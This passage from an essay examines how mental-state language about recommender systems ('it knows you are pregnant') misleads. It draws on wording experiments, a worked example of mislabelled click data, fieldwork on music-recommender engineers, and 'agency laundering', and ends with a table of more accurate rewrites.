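The features help with prediction. On Amazon's beauty products, the product a customer bought next was among the system's top ten suggestions 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best rival. Accuracy fell on all four datasets when the researchers kept the features that Mistral-7B rejected. Increasing the weight of the skin-care features raised the number of skin-care recommendations from 6,819 to 7,011, or about 3 per cent, so the ranking uses those features.

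None of these tests involved asking customers why they bought something. In one case study, the system assigns a customer the intent "brand trust" and recommends a hair oil from a brand she has bought before. Xia and colleagues take the match with her earlier purchases as a sign that the system has captured her underlying motivations. She may trust the brand, but she may also have bought its products because they were discounted. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with ordinary clustering for comparison, they also called the resulting clusters "intents". The word seems to describe a component's role in the design, regardless of what the component contains.

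Gena, who wants software to form hypotheses about users' minds, uses even more explicit names, such as "user-believes" and "user-feels", for entries in her planned system's memory. McDermott's challenge applies to these too, but she partly answers it by including confidence values and calling for ways for users to contest what the system assumes. Her plans for testing the system are less reassuring, because they include checking whether the hypotheses agree with the judgements of other people or experts. An expert might find it plausible that a customer who keeps closing a page of prams is grieving, even if she closes it because she dislikes how the prams look.

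### How a name can hide a missing measurement

A click doesn't show why someone clicked or whether they were glad they did. Giving click data the wrong name can make engineers forget this.

Suppose an engineer at a video app for parents stores the estimated probability of a click in a variable called "user_preference". For new parents, the value is 0.10 for a calm guide to feeding and 0.20 for a video called "Five signs your newborn is in danger". The team reports that new parents prefer the second video by two to one, so the app shows it more often. Clicks rise, and the team next reports that the app is meeting parents' preferences better than ever. Nobody suggests surveying parents, because the team already seems to have measured what they prefer.

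Now suppose that 80 per cent of the people who open the guide are glad they watched it, compared with 25 per cent of those who open the alarming video. Out of every 100 people who see each video in their feed,

feeding guide: 100 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 are glad they watched

alarming video: 100 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 are glad they watched

The app has promoted the worse video. If the variable had been called "p_click", readers of the first report would have seen that new parents click on the alarming video twice as often, and someone at the meeting might then have asked whether the parents liked it.

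The name only partly explains why a team relies on clicks. Surveys are slow and most people ignore them, so a team with accurate names might still use clicks. But a team that knows clicks are a substitute for satisfaction has a reason to check occasionally how good a substitute they are.

What users engage with can differ in practice from what they prefer. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one and found that users did not prefer the political posts that the engagement-based ranking selected for them.

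In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering, explained that the company had added watch time to its ranking in 2012 because people often clicked on videos they didn't go on to watch. It later began to survey viewers, because people don't value all the time they spend watching. Most viewers don't answer, so engineers trained a model to predict what they would have said. If those engineers call its output "satisfaction", they risk again mistaking a measure for what viewers value, since the people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

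### How music engineers talk

The anthropologist Nick Seaver spent several years studying people who build music recommenders in the United States. In a 2019 article, "Captivating Algorithms", he reports that they tended to describe their purpose as "hooking" people, or getting them to use a service often and for a long time. The word expresses the developers' own motives. Developers once judged a recommender mainly by how accurately it predicted users' ratings, but Seaver describes a shift towards what he calls captivation metrics, which measure whether users stay.

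Seaver compares recommenders to animal traps. A trap suits the habits of its prey because its maker knew those habits, and it works even when the maker is absent. We can explain this without saying that the trap itself knows anything. The comparison fits recommenders less well in one respect, because training can find habits that none of the engineers knew about.

He also objects to talk of "the algorithm" as if it were a single thing that acts alone. His earlier essay "Knowing Algorithms" describes these systems as having hundreds of hands reaching into them to adjust and replace parts. Such fieldwork is good evidence of how a group of engineers talk and how they see their work, but it can't show whether a team that used different words would have built a different recommender.

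### Experiments that change the wording

The evidence about the public is more direct. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote two descriptions for each of 16 invented products. The human-like description of one product, a restaurant recommender called re-Commender, said that it "understands your dining preferences" and "remembers" the user's ratings. The plainer one said that it "creates a model of your dining inclinations" and "stores" the ratings. Across two studies, 954 people saw the products in eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other plainly. They chose the product they would trust more for themselves, the one that would work better for users in general, or both.

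Overall, the wording made almost no difference. Of 4,985 choices about personal trust, 51 per cent went to the product with the human-like description, which was not significantly different from half.

The recommenders were an exception. The researchers had paired re-Commender, the restaurant app, with IntelliTrade, an app that suggests investments. Most people chose re-Commender under either wording, and one explained that a hobby involves lower stakes than money. But changing a few verbs still affected how many chose it. In the first study, 74 per cent chose re-Commender for themselves when it had the human-like description, and 58 per cent did when IntelliTrade had it.

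In the second study, the human-like descriptions of the same two apps used words for independent action, such as choosing or monitoring, instead of words for knowing. The difference fell to 8 points, which could easily be chance. With both studies combined, the preference for the human-like wording was significant (p = 0.004). There were eight pairs, so one might well have stood out by luck. A strict correction for this multiplies the p-value by eight, to about 0.03, which is still below the usual limit of 0.05. The corresponding result for how well the apps would work for other people (p = 0.04) is not significant after the same correction.

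The second study also used words for knowing to describe other products, including a pair of shopping assistants, which are similar to recommenders. For the shopping assistants, 161 of 305 people (53 per cent) chose the human-like description for themselves, which is no clear preference. So the experiments are some evidence that "knows your preferences" can make a recommender seem more trustworthy, but not that it generally does.

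Some features of the study's design may have hidden a larger effect. Many of the plain descriptions kept some human-like language. For example, both descriptions of a driverless lorry said it never gets tired or distracted. The participants also never saw a recommendation, and someone who has used a feed for a year has far better evidence about it than a sentence of advertising provides.

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) varied only the term used for a system. In their first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", and rated the system's properties and how well it would perform 13 tasks, including making shopping recommendations, compared with a human. In the second study, 622 people read about a system that either assigned maintenance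 work in a factory or evaluated employees from recordings of their calls. The choice of term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it.

Survey questions about "algorithms" and "AI" may therefore get different answers about the same software. The findings are weaker evidence about the words "knows" and "wants", which the researchers didn't test, and the systems in the second study weren't recommenders. In the first study, people with a greater affinity for technology were less inclined to see the systems as human-like but thought them more capable. This suggests that a person can have great confidence in what a system can do without thinking that it has a mind.

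### Who gets the blame

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500. Christie's said that an artificial intelligence had created it. Obvious, a Parisian collective, had selected, printed and sold the picture, which was apparently made with code lightly adapted from that of a young artist, Robbie Barrat. Barrat received none of the money.

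In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how wording affects whom people hold responsible. About 320 people read a story about the making of an AI-generated picture. The story described the AI either as a tool that an artist used or as an artist in its own right. The picture then either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breach of copyright. People who had read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When they divided the money or the fine among the humans, they likewise gave the technologist a larger share and the artist a smaller one. The effect of the wording did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad.

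In this experiment, human-like language shifted some responsibility from the artist who used the system to the person who built it and to the system itself, rather than letting everyone involved escape responsibility, as critics often worry it will. The artist was still held more responsible than any other person under both descriptions.

It isn't clear how this applies to recommenders. If a shop rents its ranking software, the shop is in roughly the artist's position and the supplier in the technologist's. Saying that "the algorithm decided" might then help the shop and hurt the supplier. A platform such as Instagram or TikTok both builds and uses its ranking, so the two effects could cancel out. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a feed.

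### Agency laundering

In a 2019 paper on information technologies, Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for the way an organisation can benefit from such shifts. An organisation does this when it uses a technology to take some action and lets the technology obscure the organisation's moral responsibility, so that other people don't demand an explanation when things go wrong. The term is modelled on money laundering, which hides where money came from.

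One of their examples is Facebook's automated advertising categories. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could target people interested in "Jew hater". Software, not an employee, had generated the category from what users had entered in their profiles. Facebook removed it after ProPublica asked about it.

An algorithm had created the category, and saying so is a useful part of an explanation. The explanation becomes laundering if it stops there and discourages people from asking why Facebook sold automatically generated audiences without checking them. Meta would be doing something similar if it blamed an algorithm's lack of understanding for the disconnected spam button that Arturo Bejar described.

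Mental-state words make it easier for a company to hide its responsibility for an outcome, because they present the system as the decision-maker. But a company can also do this without them. "This resulted from an automated process" attributes no thoughts to the system, yet it still leaves out the people who designed the process. It is better to judge a company's statement by whether readers can tell from it who could have prevented the outcome than by whether it uses mental-state words.

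### "It is only statistics"

People who dislike mental-state words often say instead that a recommender is only doing statistics. That is true of systems A and B, but "only" can make the record sound harmless. A pregnancy score is a statistic, but it is dangerous for a company to have one for a woman who has told nobody she is pregnant.

Plain wording misled some participants in the experiment by Inie and colleagues. In one description of an email assistant, the researchers had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". One participant who read that description said they would trust the assistant with their data more than any AI, although it was the same product. Another preferred a legal program because they thought it didn't use neural networks, when the researchers had only changed the term to "weighted networks".

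The more cautious vocabulary in recommender research has the same drawback. The term "behavioural mode" avoids claims about what people think or want, but few customers would guess from it that a shop can work out things they never told it, which may be the most important fact for them. The Amazon researchers, for example, could type "new parents" into a search box and get a list of likely ones based on their volunteers' purchases.

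A company can describe its inferences about users without mentioning minds by stating what trait it infers, what evidence it uses, how often the inference is right, and what it does with the result. For example, a hypothetical retailer could write, "We use your purchases to estimate whether you are expecting a baby. About one in three of these estimates is right, and we use them to choose advertisements." This wording attributes no knowledge to the software, and a customer who read it would have a much better idea of whether to object.

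### Why people keep the words, and how they help with a feed

Mental-state words also give users a quick way to predict what a feed will show next. They suggest a remedy when the feed goes wrong, because people know to deal with a false belief by looking for its cause and supplying better information. A user who says her feed thinks she is getting married may find the wedding video she watched for a friend, delete it from her history and mark the next few wedding videos as uninteresting. She would do much the same if she understood how embeddings work.

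Meta now builds this way of thinking into its products. On Instagram, a feature called "Your Algorithm" shows people topics the software has inferred interest them and lets them ask for more or less of each. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write a post beginning "Dear Algo" to say what they would like to see.

Inie and colleagues distinguish describing a system in human terms from building human features into it. "Dear Algo" is closer to the second, since it gives the feed a nickname and invites people to write to it. This is useful because most people find it easier to write "fewer baby videos, please" than to work out which of their clicks led to the videos.

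But a letter also creates expectations. A person who read "please stop showing me baby videos, I've had a miscarriage" would understand that prams and maternity clothes should go too, and would still remember next month. Software might only lower the scores of items that match the words "baby videos", or it might do the opposite of what she asked, like the Spotify system that responded to "no electronic music" with more of it. A friendly confirmation on the screen would not tell her whether the ranking had changed, but she can check by counting the baby videos in, say, her next hundred recommendations and comparing that with the number before.

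The word "your" in "Your Algorithm" may also suggest that the user is responsible for what she sees. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* offers a loose comparison. It reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. People generally gave someone more credit for good text from a language model if the model had been trained on that person's earlier work. For harmful text, this personalisation made no significant difference to the blame, with a partial exception in China. If people judge feeds the same way, a company that says "you trained it" may not persuade them to blame the user for a harmful recommendation. They would have good reason not to blame her, since she can adjust some topics but can't change what the company trains the ranking to increase.

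### Five sentences rewritten

The table pairs five common statements about recommenders with versions limited to what the evidence usually supports. The last column gives the kind of evidence that would justify a stronger claim.

| Common sentence | What the evidence usually supports | What would support more |
|---|---|---|
| "It knows you are pregnant." | "People who bought what you bought often went on to buy prams, so the store is showing you prams." | A record of pregnancy that the ranking uses, with figures for how often it is right |
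| "It wants you to stay." | "The company makes money when you stay, and its software picks videos that people like you tend to keep watching." | Proof that the software gives up a click now to keep you longer, and changes its method when that stops working |
| "It thinks I'm depressed." | "I'm seeing a lot of videos about depression, probably because of something that I or similar users watched." | A label or written profile that mentions depression and affects what I see |
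| "It understands my taste." | "I like many of the things it recommends." | Good recommendations when my circumstances change, and correct predictions of what I would dislike and why |
| "The algorithm decided to show you this." | "The company's software gave this post a high score, using a formula that people at the company chose." | A language model that weighed reasons for showing the post, and evidence that those reasons affected the ranking |

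The rewritten sentences depend on the system. If a store runs system B and your record contains "expecting a baby: 0.11", the first sentence should be "The store's software estimates an 11 per cent chance that you are pregnant." This is more worrying than the sentence about prams, because it means the store has deliberately looked for pregnancies, but it is a much weaker claim than "It knows". For a recommender trained on long-run engagement, the second sentence can add that the software chooses videos partly for their effect on how much you will watch later.

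People won't avoid mental-state words in everyday conversation, and a woman who tells a friend that her phone thinks she is pregnant doesn't need correcting. The longer descriptions that avoid these words are for engineers naming variables, journalists writing headlines and companies answering complaints, because their readers often can't ask what they meant.
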